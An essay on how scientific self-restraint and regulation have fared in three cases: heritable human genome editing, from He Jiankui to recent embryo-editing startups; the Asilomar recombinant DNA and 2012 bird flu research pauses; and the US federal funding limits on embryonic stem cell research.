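He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need in order to infect cells. Starting in 2017, he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, though one couple later withdrew. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the project offered these couples treatment they could not otherwise get, and paid for it. The edit did little for their children, since washing the sperm already prevents infection at conception.

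His paperwork included an ethics approval in a hospital's name. Investigators in Guangdong province later concluded that he had forged it, and that other people had given blood in place of the HIV-positive men so that the clinic would not detect the virus. The application compared the project with IVF, whose development had earned a Nobel Prize, so he evidently expected honour rather than prison.

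Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in autumn 2018, and a third child followed in 2019. The edits were poor. None reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, one twin seemed to have kept a working copy of the gene, and the changes appeared to differ from cell to cell.

Quite a few people knew about He Jiankui's project before it became public. Michael Deem, his former supervisor at Rice, took part in it. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him at Stanford, knew of his plans from 2016. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, heard early in 2018 and tried to talk him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email and objected. Some of them urged him to get proper ethical approval, and he told them he had. None of them went public or managed to stop him. Worried colleagues abroad had no designated office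 to report the project to.

Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found the trial's entry in a Chinese registry and published the story on 25 November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. The Associated Press, which had been preparing its own report with He Jiankui's cooperation, followed within hours, and He released videos announcing the births. When he spoke at the summit three days later, the chair, David Baltimore, called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

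The university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The judges had to use that general offence because China's rule against implanting edited embryos was a ministry guideline with no criminal penalty. In 2021 the government made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

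### Moratorium or regulation

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including several inventors of CRISPR techniques, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. As BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains, they wanted countries to agree not to approve edited pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met". They were not asking for a permanent ban. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, supported them.

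Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, declined to sign. She thought a moratorium had in effect been in place for years, and she preferred strict regulation that would show researchers a route to responsible use. Baltimore worried that a moratorium would be hard to lift once the facts changed. The signatories could reply that the softer wording of 2015 had just failed, though opponents could point out that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and deceived a clinic, so he would probably have ignored a moratorium too. I find neither reply decisive, because nobody in 2015 had the power to refuse permission, and using the word "moratorium" would not have given anyone that power.

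In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he planned to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene, perhaps within months. He then switched to targeting a mutation that causes deafness and found deaf couples to approach. He said he would not go ahead without official approval, and in October the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature. Nobody has reported a birth from his work. Rebrikov pursued his plans even after seeing what happened to He Jiankui, but he stopped when his own government withheld permission.

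### The companies

Nobody announced a serious attempt for several years after that, until businesses began to in 2025. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a meeting that June in Berkeley, California, where about a hundred scientists, investors and prospective parents discussed genetically engineering children. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had edited embryos in an academic laboratory for years, told the magazine that he had seen no sign of anyone moving towards clinical use until several companies appeared at once.

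Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, was the first to announce such plans publicly. "We want to be the company that does this in the light," she told NPR (2025). Her first embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics, in New York. In its launch statement, Origin promised to do only research, to work only in the United States, and to submit to independent ethics review. By September it was testing its method on cells (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

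Preventive, in San Francisco, has more money. Its founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced $30 million in October 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, noted that this was the largest known investment in the field. According to The Independent, the backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. Katherine Long, who investigated the company for the Wall Street Journal, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington calls that inaccurate and says there will be no baby until research shows the method is safe. Long also found that Preventive was looking at the United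 Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

Other founders are less guarded. Bootstrap Bio asks on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. The company was about 18 months old when Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) appeared. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told the Berkeley meeting that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". He suggested that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

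Berry's view of the market is hard to dismiss. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. Editing is the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child if every embryo would inherit the disease, which can happen when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that put such cases at fewer than a dozen US births a year, and probably fewer still. India may have up to 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands with sickle cell disease.

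Harrington has suggested that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle. Twelve American couples having three cycles each at the higher price would bring in $180,000 a year, too little to give investors a return on $30 million. Investors may be acting partly from philanthropy, and Preventive is a public benefit corporation that says it works only on disease. But to make a profit, it will have to treat couples who could have used screening, or sell traits that have nothing to do with illness. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, expects the latter and calls it "baby improvement". Intelligence and height depend on so many genes that editing may never alter them much, but a company can still sell it to parents who hope it will.

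### A ten-year moratorium and a better technique

In May 2025, three organisations from the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists measures to support it: stronger national laws, no funding or academic credit for those who go ahead without approval, and limits on their access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. The three groups repeated it in November 2025, after the reports about startups. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the claim that the technology was ready.

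The signatories' members develop treatments that edit the cells of living patients, making changes that children do not inherit, and they could lose public trust if there were a scandal over edited babies. This interest gives them a solid reason to keep the restriction, but it also makes them poor judges of whether a rival approach might someday do better.

Much of the case for waiting rested on the damage that CRISPR does to embryos, and that part has weakened. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested base editing, which changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. The team, led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University, targeted two sites, one in a gene that affects cholesterol and one that controls a form of haemoglobin. They found about two dozen chromosome breaks at the target sites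 in 23 cells from embryos treated with ordinary CRISPR. Both targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos. When the team injected the editor as a protein, about a third of the embryos developed normally to later stages.

Two problems remain. In seven of the nine embryos that the team could check for mosaicism, the edit differed between cells. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing, so it could approve an embryo whose other cells carry the wrong sequence. The editing tool also altered unintended sites, and the worst of these was altered in about 37% of the DNA readings. The guide for the cholesterol gene caused almost no such errors. Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use premature. Three of them work for Genomic Prediction, a company that sells embryo testing.

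In *Human Possibilities*, the newsletter writer ctrlalthuman (2026) treats the experiment as proof that the 2025 moratorium had no force, since researchers edited embryos anyway and the only consequence was a rebuke from the head of one of the societies. But there was probably no breach, because the societies objected to clinical use and Egli's team started no pregnancies. The same month, Cambridge scientists funded by Wellcome and Britain's Medical Research Council published base-editing work on human embryos, done to learn what one gene does in early development (University of Cambridge, 2026). The rebuke does reveal a weakness in the restriction, which permits the research that removes the main technical reason for obeying it. The chemist Alexis Komor said "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future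 uses*.

### The American budget rider

No US statute makes it a crime to create a gene-edited baby. Congress instead blocks the practice through a rider, a short clause it has attached to the annual budget since December 2015. A company that wants to test a new biological product in people must first apply to the FDA, and it may normally begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Section 734 of *H. R. 5371*, the 2026 budget act, bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application involving an embryo with a heritable modification. The law treats any such application as "not received", so the thirty-day period never begins.

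This is an easy and effective way to stop a company that wants a lawful American business, but it doesn't cover laboratory research or clinics in other countries, and it expires with each budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, and the full committee restored it. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clause is also in the 2027 bill that the House passed in June 2026. Manhattan Genomics said on its website that it was lobbying to revise the clause. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal bar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. These laws let patients try treatments that the FDA has not approved, but they don't fit embryos well, and a state cannot lift a federal prohibition.

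Patent licensing adds a private barrier to the public one. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and the related technique of prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification. A startup hoping to sell its service to American patients would have trouble ignoring the patent holder.

### Whether the restriction harms patients

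Harrington argues that treating an adult's genetic disease is difficult and usually cannot undo the damage, whereas an embryo has few cells to correct and no symptoms yet. Center for Genetics and Society's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026) quotes his statement that preventive editing could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century". Gene therapies for living patients can cost millions of dollars each, and one patient died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment.

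Screening also fails more couples than the figure of a dozen births suggests. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, gives the example of an older woman who produces only a couple of embryos per cycle and may need many cycles to get a healthy one. Repairing the affected embryos could spare her the extra cycles. Jerabek and colleagues make the same point about the low birth rates after screening. But a clinic would have to introduce the editing tool before anyone can tell which embryos carry the mutation, so it would have to edit healthy ones too.

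For now these patients lose little, because no doctor can offer them a safe edit. Smith and Hunt (2026) are right, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, that safety remains unproven. The loss would grow if somebody solved mosaicism. A rule that bars the regulator from reviewing applications would then also keep it from learning that the facts had changed, and would push the first trials towards countries with less supervision.

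The American rider already denies some patients mitochondrial replacement, which helps women whose mitochondria (the small structures that power cells) carry a serious disease. Doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, without editing any genes. Britain and Australia permit the procedure, and a team in Newcastle reported eight births in 2025. Congress wrote the rider out of fear of designer babies, but it also blocks this treatment because mitochondrial DNA is inherited and the clause covers any "heritable genetic modification".

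### What prison and disgrace deterred

He Jiankui is a poor example of failed deterrence, because he did not think he was risking prison or his career. The penalties were vague until the court applied them to him. Since then there has been no confirmed birth of another edited child, although the basic method is public and many IVF laboratories could attempt it. Rebrikov backed down, and the startups promise to do research before trying to produce babies. Some of that restraint comes from fear of producing a sick child, which would ruin a company with or without a law, and nobody can cleanly separate that fear from the fear of punishment.

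Disgrace has worked best on people who depend on the good opinion of other scientists. In a column reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist had heard from researchers who secretly favour a more relaxed approach to embryo editing, but most were too timid to say so publicly, no doubt with He Jiankui's fate in mind. Fear of disgrace restrains conduct but also hides dissent, so the public consensus looks firmer than it is. It restrains founders and investors much less, because their money comes from people who admire boldness. Disgrace did not end He's own career either. In a 2025 talk summarised by Foong (2025) in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the Stanford lawyer Henry Greely noted that He is out of prison and editing genes again, without the Chinese government's support.

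Demand would have been a better guide than the severity of the punishment to whether people would break the rule, if the drafter counted everyone who stood to gain. In 2015, a count of patients who needed germline editing would have been nearly as low as the count for cloning. It would have missed a scientist who wanted to be first, couples who wanted fertility treatment they could not otherwise get, and investors who had a much larger market in mind than rare disease.

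## Pauses that researchers impose on themselves: recombinant DNA and bird flu

He Jiankui ignored a consensus that gave nobody the power to stop him. Twice before, biologists had paused their own work although nobody could force them to. In July 1974 molecular biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In January 2012 flu researchers put off experiments that might help a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals. Nobody has found a breach of either pause while it lasted. Both covered work that laboratories could already do or were about to try, so they tested researchers' willingness to comply, which the 14-day rule did not do for its first few decades.

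### What Berg's committee asked colleagues to defer

In 1970 Paul Berg, at Stanford, suggested that his student Janet Mertz put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, phoned Berg to urge him to drop it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering. She gave up the experiment.

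By 1973 another of Berg's students, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had copied animal DNA inside bacteria. They used plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside a bacterium and can carry foreign genes. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and that some planned the tumour virus experiment Berg had abandoned. "I was really shocked," Berg told the magazine.

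Berg then chaired a committee for the National Academy of Sciences. Its eleven members, including Cohen and Boyer, published their request in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance not found in nature
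- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The committee asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, not to stop such work. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

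The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, also knows of no violations. Molecular biologists had little to gain from a secret violation, because they got credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed it. But the pause lasted only seven months, and the committee's letter mentions just "several groups" planning to use the new methods. Even if twenty laboratories could have done the deferred experiments, they would have had fewer than twelve laboratory-years in total in which to violate the moratorium.

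The moratorium also did not stop people from preparing to profit from recombinant DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force.

### From a pause to graded rules

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and 16 reporters also came. The reporters agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. The participants decided that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on leaving and treated all their waste. For riskier experiments, they also had to use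 weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

Scientists could now put animal virus DNA into bacteria at the third level, if they used weakened strains. The participants still ruled out copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The moratorium ended much as the scientists who called for it had planned, with only one of their two alternative conditions met. They had a containment scheme they considered adequate, but they had not measured the hazard. According to the conference's own statement, scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria fared outside the laboratory, and less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them.

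An NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules the day the meeting closed, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. It loosened them at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s. That fits the definition of erosion, since restricted experiments became easier to do, but the conference had called its risk ratings provisional and expected to revise them in either direction. Evidence also supported the change. Researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and tests of the weakened strains went well. Politics probably helped too. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) connects the relaxation with the Reagan administration's wider programme of deregulation.

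### The insulin race

By early 1977 several teams were competing to be the first to clone a mammalian gene, meaning to copy it inside bacteria, and the insulin gene was the one they most wanted. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had built a plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to use than those NIH allowed. The NIH committee provisionally approved it in mid-January, but nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard of the approval secondhand, by telephone. He thought he had permission and started work.

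The laboratory learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. Ullrich already had his clones, and the team kept growing and examining them until at least 3 March. The department chairman, William Rutter, eventually told an NIH deputy director about it in an informal call. He later testified that he had wanted "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and cloned the gene again with a plasmid that NIH certified in April. The university announced its success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently heard about it only in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter at *Science*, called to ask about it. A Senate hearing followed, but the university and NIH took no further action.

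Cook-Deegan counts this breach as inadvertent, which is a fair description of January but too lenient for February. In 1995 a federal judge, deciding a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, found that the researchers had knowingly carried on, kept DNA from the banned plasmid, and published data from it as if the data came from the approved one. The laboratory's head, Howard Goodman, had written in his notes of a call to the new company Genentech: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge relied heavily on analysis by Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who had led a rival team, but the university's own expert agreed with part of it. In 1997 an appeals court reversed the ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable, but held the disputed claims invalid for another reason.

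The breach put nobody in particular danger. Tests completed that May suggested that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was the safest option available, and the plasmid Ullrich used to repeat the experiment was less safe. The NIH committee met every three months, while the competitors worked around the clock. A permit system that slow gives people a reason to start without permission, especially when they expect approval.

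Congress was also considering bills to regulate the field that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the violation might have led to a stricter law. Fear of legislation encouraged scientists to obey the guidelines, but it also gave anyone who had broken them a good reason to keep quiet.

Others did comply, despite the burden. In 1978 Gilbert's team travelled to Porton Down, a British government research site, because its work on the human insulin gene required a maximum-containment laboratory. Charles Thomas, at Harvard Medical School, said openly that he thought the dangers were imaginary. When an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the agency suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators concluded that the problem was paperwork and that his laboratory had followed the rules.

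### Martin Cline's experiment abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), committed the deliberate breach in July 1980. He took bone marrow cells from two young women with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, treated the cells with recombinant DNA and returned them to the patients. He treated one woman in Israel and the other, who was 16, in Italy.

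Cline had spent 14 months trying to get approval from UCLA's ethics board. He had promised to cut the DNA into fragments first to avoid the recombinant DNA guidelines. Abroad, he used it whole and told both patients that he was not using recombinant DNA. All four outside experts who reviewed the proposal thought it premature, and the board rejected it the day after he finished treating the second patient. Both women lived for more than a decade, with the help of other treatments.

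US rules still applied to Cline abroad, because the guidelines covered any experiment that used molecules created with US federal money, and the rules protecting research subjects covered UCLA's staff wherever they worked. Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. Cline denied doing the experiment when an NIH ethicist telephoned him, but the Los Angeles Times broke the story in October. UCLA asked him to step down temporarily as head of his division while it investigated, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980).

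Cline later resigned the post. NIH ended several of his grants early, and for three years he had to attach its report on the affair to certain applications, including any for NIH money. Cook-Deegan considers this fair, because Cline probably wanted to enhance his reputation and the punishment mainly damaged it. The penalty also depended on Cline wanting more grants. Colleagues had heard rumours before the story broke, and some of He Jiankui's colleagues had likewise known of his plans. In all three cases (Cline's, He Jiankui's and UCSF's), the breach became public only when a journalist reported it.

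### Companies outside the guidelines

Withholding grants gave NIH no leverage over companies it did not fund. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed NIH's guidelines voluntarily, and *Pathogen Security* also describes their use spreading beyond government-funded institutions. Neither explains how anyone checked compliance. Yi, however, thinks the commercial race to clone genes after Asilomar provides little evidence of effective regulation.

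Local government had more power over companies. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and asked a board of residents to examine the risks. The city lifted the ban early in 1977 and adopted rules stricter than NIH's. A new biotechnology company needed building permits, drains and investors, so it could not easily ignore the city. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge while the company was seeking permission to grow them on a much larger scale. Biogen insisted that the bacteria were harmless, but its president still had to collect samples from the sewers and answer questions from officials.

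Scheffler finds that companies came to prefer having such rules because a town with settled regulations was less likely to turn against a laboratory after investors had paid for it. Ninety communities around Boston had passed their own by 2024. But these rules let companies do the work under conditions, so we can learn little from them about whether companies would have accepted a ban.

### The bird flu pause

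H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers, and a fierce public argument began.

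On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced in both journals a 60-day pause in some of their research. They said they would not do any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) lists both team leaders among its signers, along with the Nobel laureate Peter Doherty and Nancy Cox, who ran the influenza division at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

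Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other organisers feared the government might step in, and he called it "a pity that it has come to this", according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). The American agencies that funded or carried out such research promised to respect the pause. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed it but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days.

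He was right. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended continuing the moratorium past its fixed end date, until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. That summer the US government proposed extending it indefinitely, until people agreed on which experiments to allow and how to contain them. Casadevall and Shenk (2012) wrote that work had "presumably not resumed", which suggests there was little formal checking.

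By October the pause's organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists with approval from their own governments should go back to work, and that waiting for every country to decide was unreasonable. In December NIH held a workshop on draft criteria for funding the research. On 23 January 2013 the original signers and one other scientist declared the pause over. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* quotes them as saying that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

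### What a year had changed

By then the journals had published both papers, after the advisory board reversed its advice, and several governments had reviewed their safety rules and reached different conclusions. Canada decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people should be handled in laboratories of the highest containment level. Dutch advisers concluded that the conditions in Fouchier's original permit, one level lower with extra precautions, were still appropriate, so he could resume the experiments much as before.

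Work could restart in the Netherlands, Canada and China, but laboratories with American funding had to wait because the United States had not finished its rules (Scientific American, *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*). The new funding criteria came out on 21 February, four weeks after the announcement.

Critics had reason to think the central question was still open. Harvard School of Public Health's *As work on lethal bird flu research resumes, debate continues* (2013) notes that the argument over safety was still going on. In 2014 US government laboratories reported several safety lapses, including one in which the deadly H5N1 strain contaminated samples of a milder bird flu. In response, a group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly quantified the risks. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies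 for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the government then paused funding for some of this research, and that the formal risk-benefit analysis came only in 2016. If the researchers had made such an analysis a condition for restarting back in 2012, they might have waited four years.

The signers' own aims were easier to meet. They had promised to explain the benefits of the research and their safety measures, and to give governments time to respond, but they had never agreed to stop if the discussion went against them. When the pause ended, Kawaoka said, "The greater risk is not doing research," according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013).

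### Why scientists kept their word

The researchers who could do the forbidden work mostly knew one another. Berg's committee included the people who had made gene cloning possible, and the 2012 signers included the leaders of both teams that had made the ferret viruses. Everyone also stopped at the same time, so researchers had less fear of losing to their rivals, provided they trusted those rivals to stop too.

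Both pauses also relied on the same few institutions. The National Academy of Sciences backed the 1974 letter, and in 2012 the institute that had sponsored both ferret studies publicly praised the pause. *Science* and *Nature* printed the announcements, and a scientist who broke either pause would have needed a journal to publish the results. The need to publish put useful pressure on scientists but was an imperfect check. According to the judge, the UCSF team got its data into *Science* by naming the wrong plasmid.

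Researchers probably accepted these pauses mainly because they expected to get back to work. Berg's committee scheduled a meeting to decide how to resume, and the flu researchers set a date. Cook-Deegan compares the DNA pause to racing drivers who "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag", and doubts that the drivers would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. The flu researchers' behaviour supports him. They accepted an extension that they expected to be short, but within months of a proposal to make the pause indefinite, they pressed to end it.

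None of this shows how a long voluntary pause would fare. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, Henry Greely warned that the method had been tried too few times to tell whether it works. In both cases the researchers also had reason to fear that the government would impose something worse, so these pauses are weak evidence of what scientists would do without that threat.

### Two readings of Asilomar

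Admirers of Asilomar say the scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped, and earned the public's trust. They did so with little data and much to gain by continuing. By acting early, they avoided a rigid law and got guidelines that could change with the evidence. Cook-Deegan thinks strict legislation would have been a serious mistake, because the feared hazards turned out to be minor.

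Critics, including the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut, see the same events as scientists keeping control of a decision that belonged to everyone. They argue that the organisers treated genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety, their own area of expertise, and left out what people might do with it, who would profit, and whether society wanted it. Berg's own recollection supports the critics' view. *Trust in Science* quotes him as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

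Some participants have conceded that the first Asilomar meeting was narrow. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* reproduces an essay by one of the few non-scientists who attended. He helped bring many of the original leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later, where the consensus was that the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately restricted it to safety.

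The critics are right about who decided, but a broader group might have made the same decision about the experiments themselves. The Cambridge board included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders, and it objected to leaving such choices to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Yet it let the research proceed, with more precautions than NIH required, and it too set aside the philosophical questions as outside its remit.

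Narrowing the question also gave biologists a way to end the moratorium. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and relax the rules if it did not. No experiment could settle whether people ought to redesign living things, so a pause that depended on the answer might have lasted indefinitely or collapsed. But because of this narrow focus, Asilomar left no agreed way of handling the moral questions, which were still unresolved when scientists began editing the genes of human embryos forty years later.

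## Rules attached to public money: stem cells and dangerous virus research

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 also decided when to restart it. A government that pays for research has more control. It can write a restriction into the terms of its grants without passing a new law, and it can enforce the restriction without a prosecutor by turning down the next application from a laboratory that breaks it.

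The terms can also cover work that the grant does not pay for. According to NIH (2026), the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 still apply, in updated form, as a "term and condition of award". A university with NIH support for such research has to follow them in all its gene-splicing work, including projects that a charity pays for. Companies without NIH money still do not have to follow them, just as they did not in the 1970s, so funding rules are strongest where scientists depend on one source of money.

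The US government has used its grants to restrict two kinds of research that many scientists wanted to continue. From 2001 to 2009 it limited work on human embryonic stem cells, and since 2014 it has limited experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

### The August 2001 cut-off

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate them from human embryos, which required destroying embryos a few days old. Congress had barred federal money for research that created or destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

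On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which federal grants could pay for research on cell lines that already existed on that date, but not for making new lines or studying any made later. (A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, in this case all descended from one embryo.) Bush did not restrict research paid for with private or state money. He said he wanted to keep taxpayers' money from encouraging the destruction of more embryos.

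Whether a laboratory had made a line by the cutoff date was as easy to check as Warnock's 14-day limit. But the supply of lines was limited. Bush said that more than 60 existed, and NIH eventually listed 78 as eligible, yet only about 21 ever became available to researchers. Some of the others failed to grow, and some owners never shared theirs. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, note that most of the early lines had also been in contact with mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to treating patients.

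Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to loosen the rule, and Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama removed the cut-off by executive order in March 2009, and NIH approved the first of the newer lines that December.

### Private, state and foreign money

A scientist who wanted to study newer stem cell lines while keeping a federal grant had to run two separate laboratories. *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, in The Scientist, describes the burden of raising private money to pay for new staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute, told the magazine, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field."

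Richer universities could afford the duplication. Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard used private money to make 17 new lines, which it offered to other scientists in 2004. The university founded a stem cell institute the same year and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Exact totals are hard to establish, but Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the announcement.

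Some states went much further. In November 2004 Californians approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, to be spent at roughly $300 million a year. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. But opponents sued, and California could not sell the bonds until 2007. New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005. American scientists could also work with partners in Britain, Israel, Singapore or Sweden, where the law allowed research on new stem cell lines.

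All of this was allowed, because Bush had refused to fund the work but had not forbidden it. The rule achieved his stated aim, since federal grants did not support the newer lines for more than seven years. But someone who had wanted it to stop American scientists from making new lines would have judged it a failure by 2004.

### How far American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues tried to measure the rule's effect on American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that predated the rule and counted how often American and foreign authors cited them each year. A falling American share alone would be weak evidence that the rule had an effect, because science was growing quickly in other countries anyway. So they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also began to grow quickly in 1998, led by American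 scientists, but had no special funding rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the unrestricted field to estimate what would have happened in the restricted one without the rule.

As an invented example, suppose the stem cell papers and the RNA papers each got 100 American citations and 100 foreign ones a year before the rule. Afterwards, the stem cell papers get 90 American citations and 200 foreign ones, a ratio of 0.45, and the RNA papers get 150 and 200, a ratio of 0.75. Dividing 0.45 by 0.75 gives 0.6, so American stem cell research is 40% below where it should have been, although American citations of the stem cell papers fell by only 10%.

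The study used a statistical model that also allowed for each paper's age and the year of each citation. It estimated the American shortfall at about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the researchers could no longer distinguish American output from the expected level. The recovery began before much state money arrived.

Universities that could raise money elsewhere did best. Over the whole period, the shortfall averaged about 33% at the 25 top-ranked American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top group recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others were still behind when the data ended. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001, while the number with only American authors fell much further.

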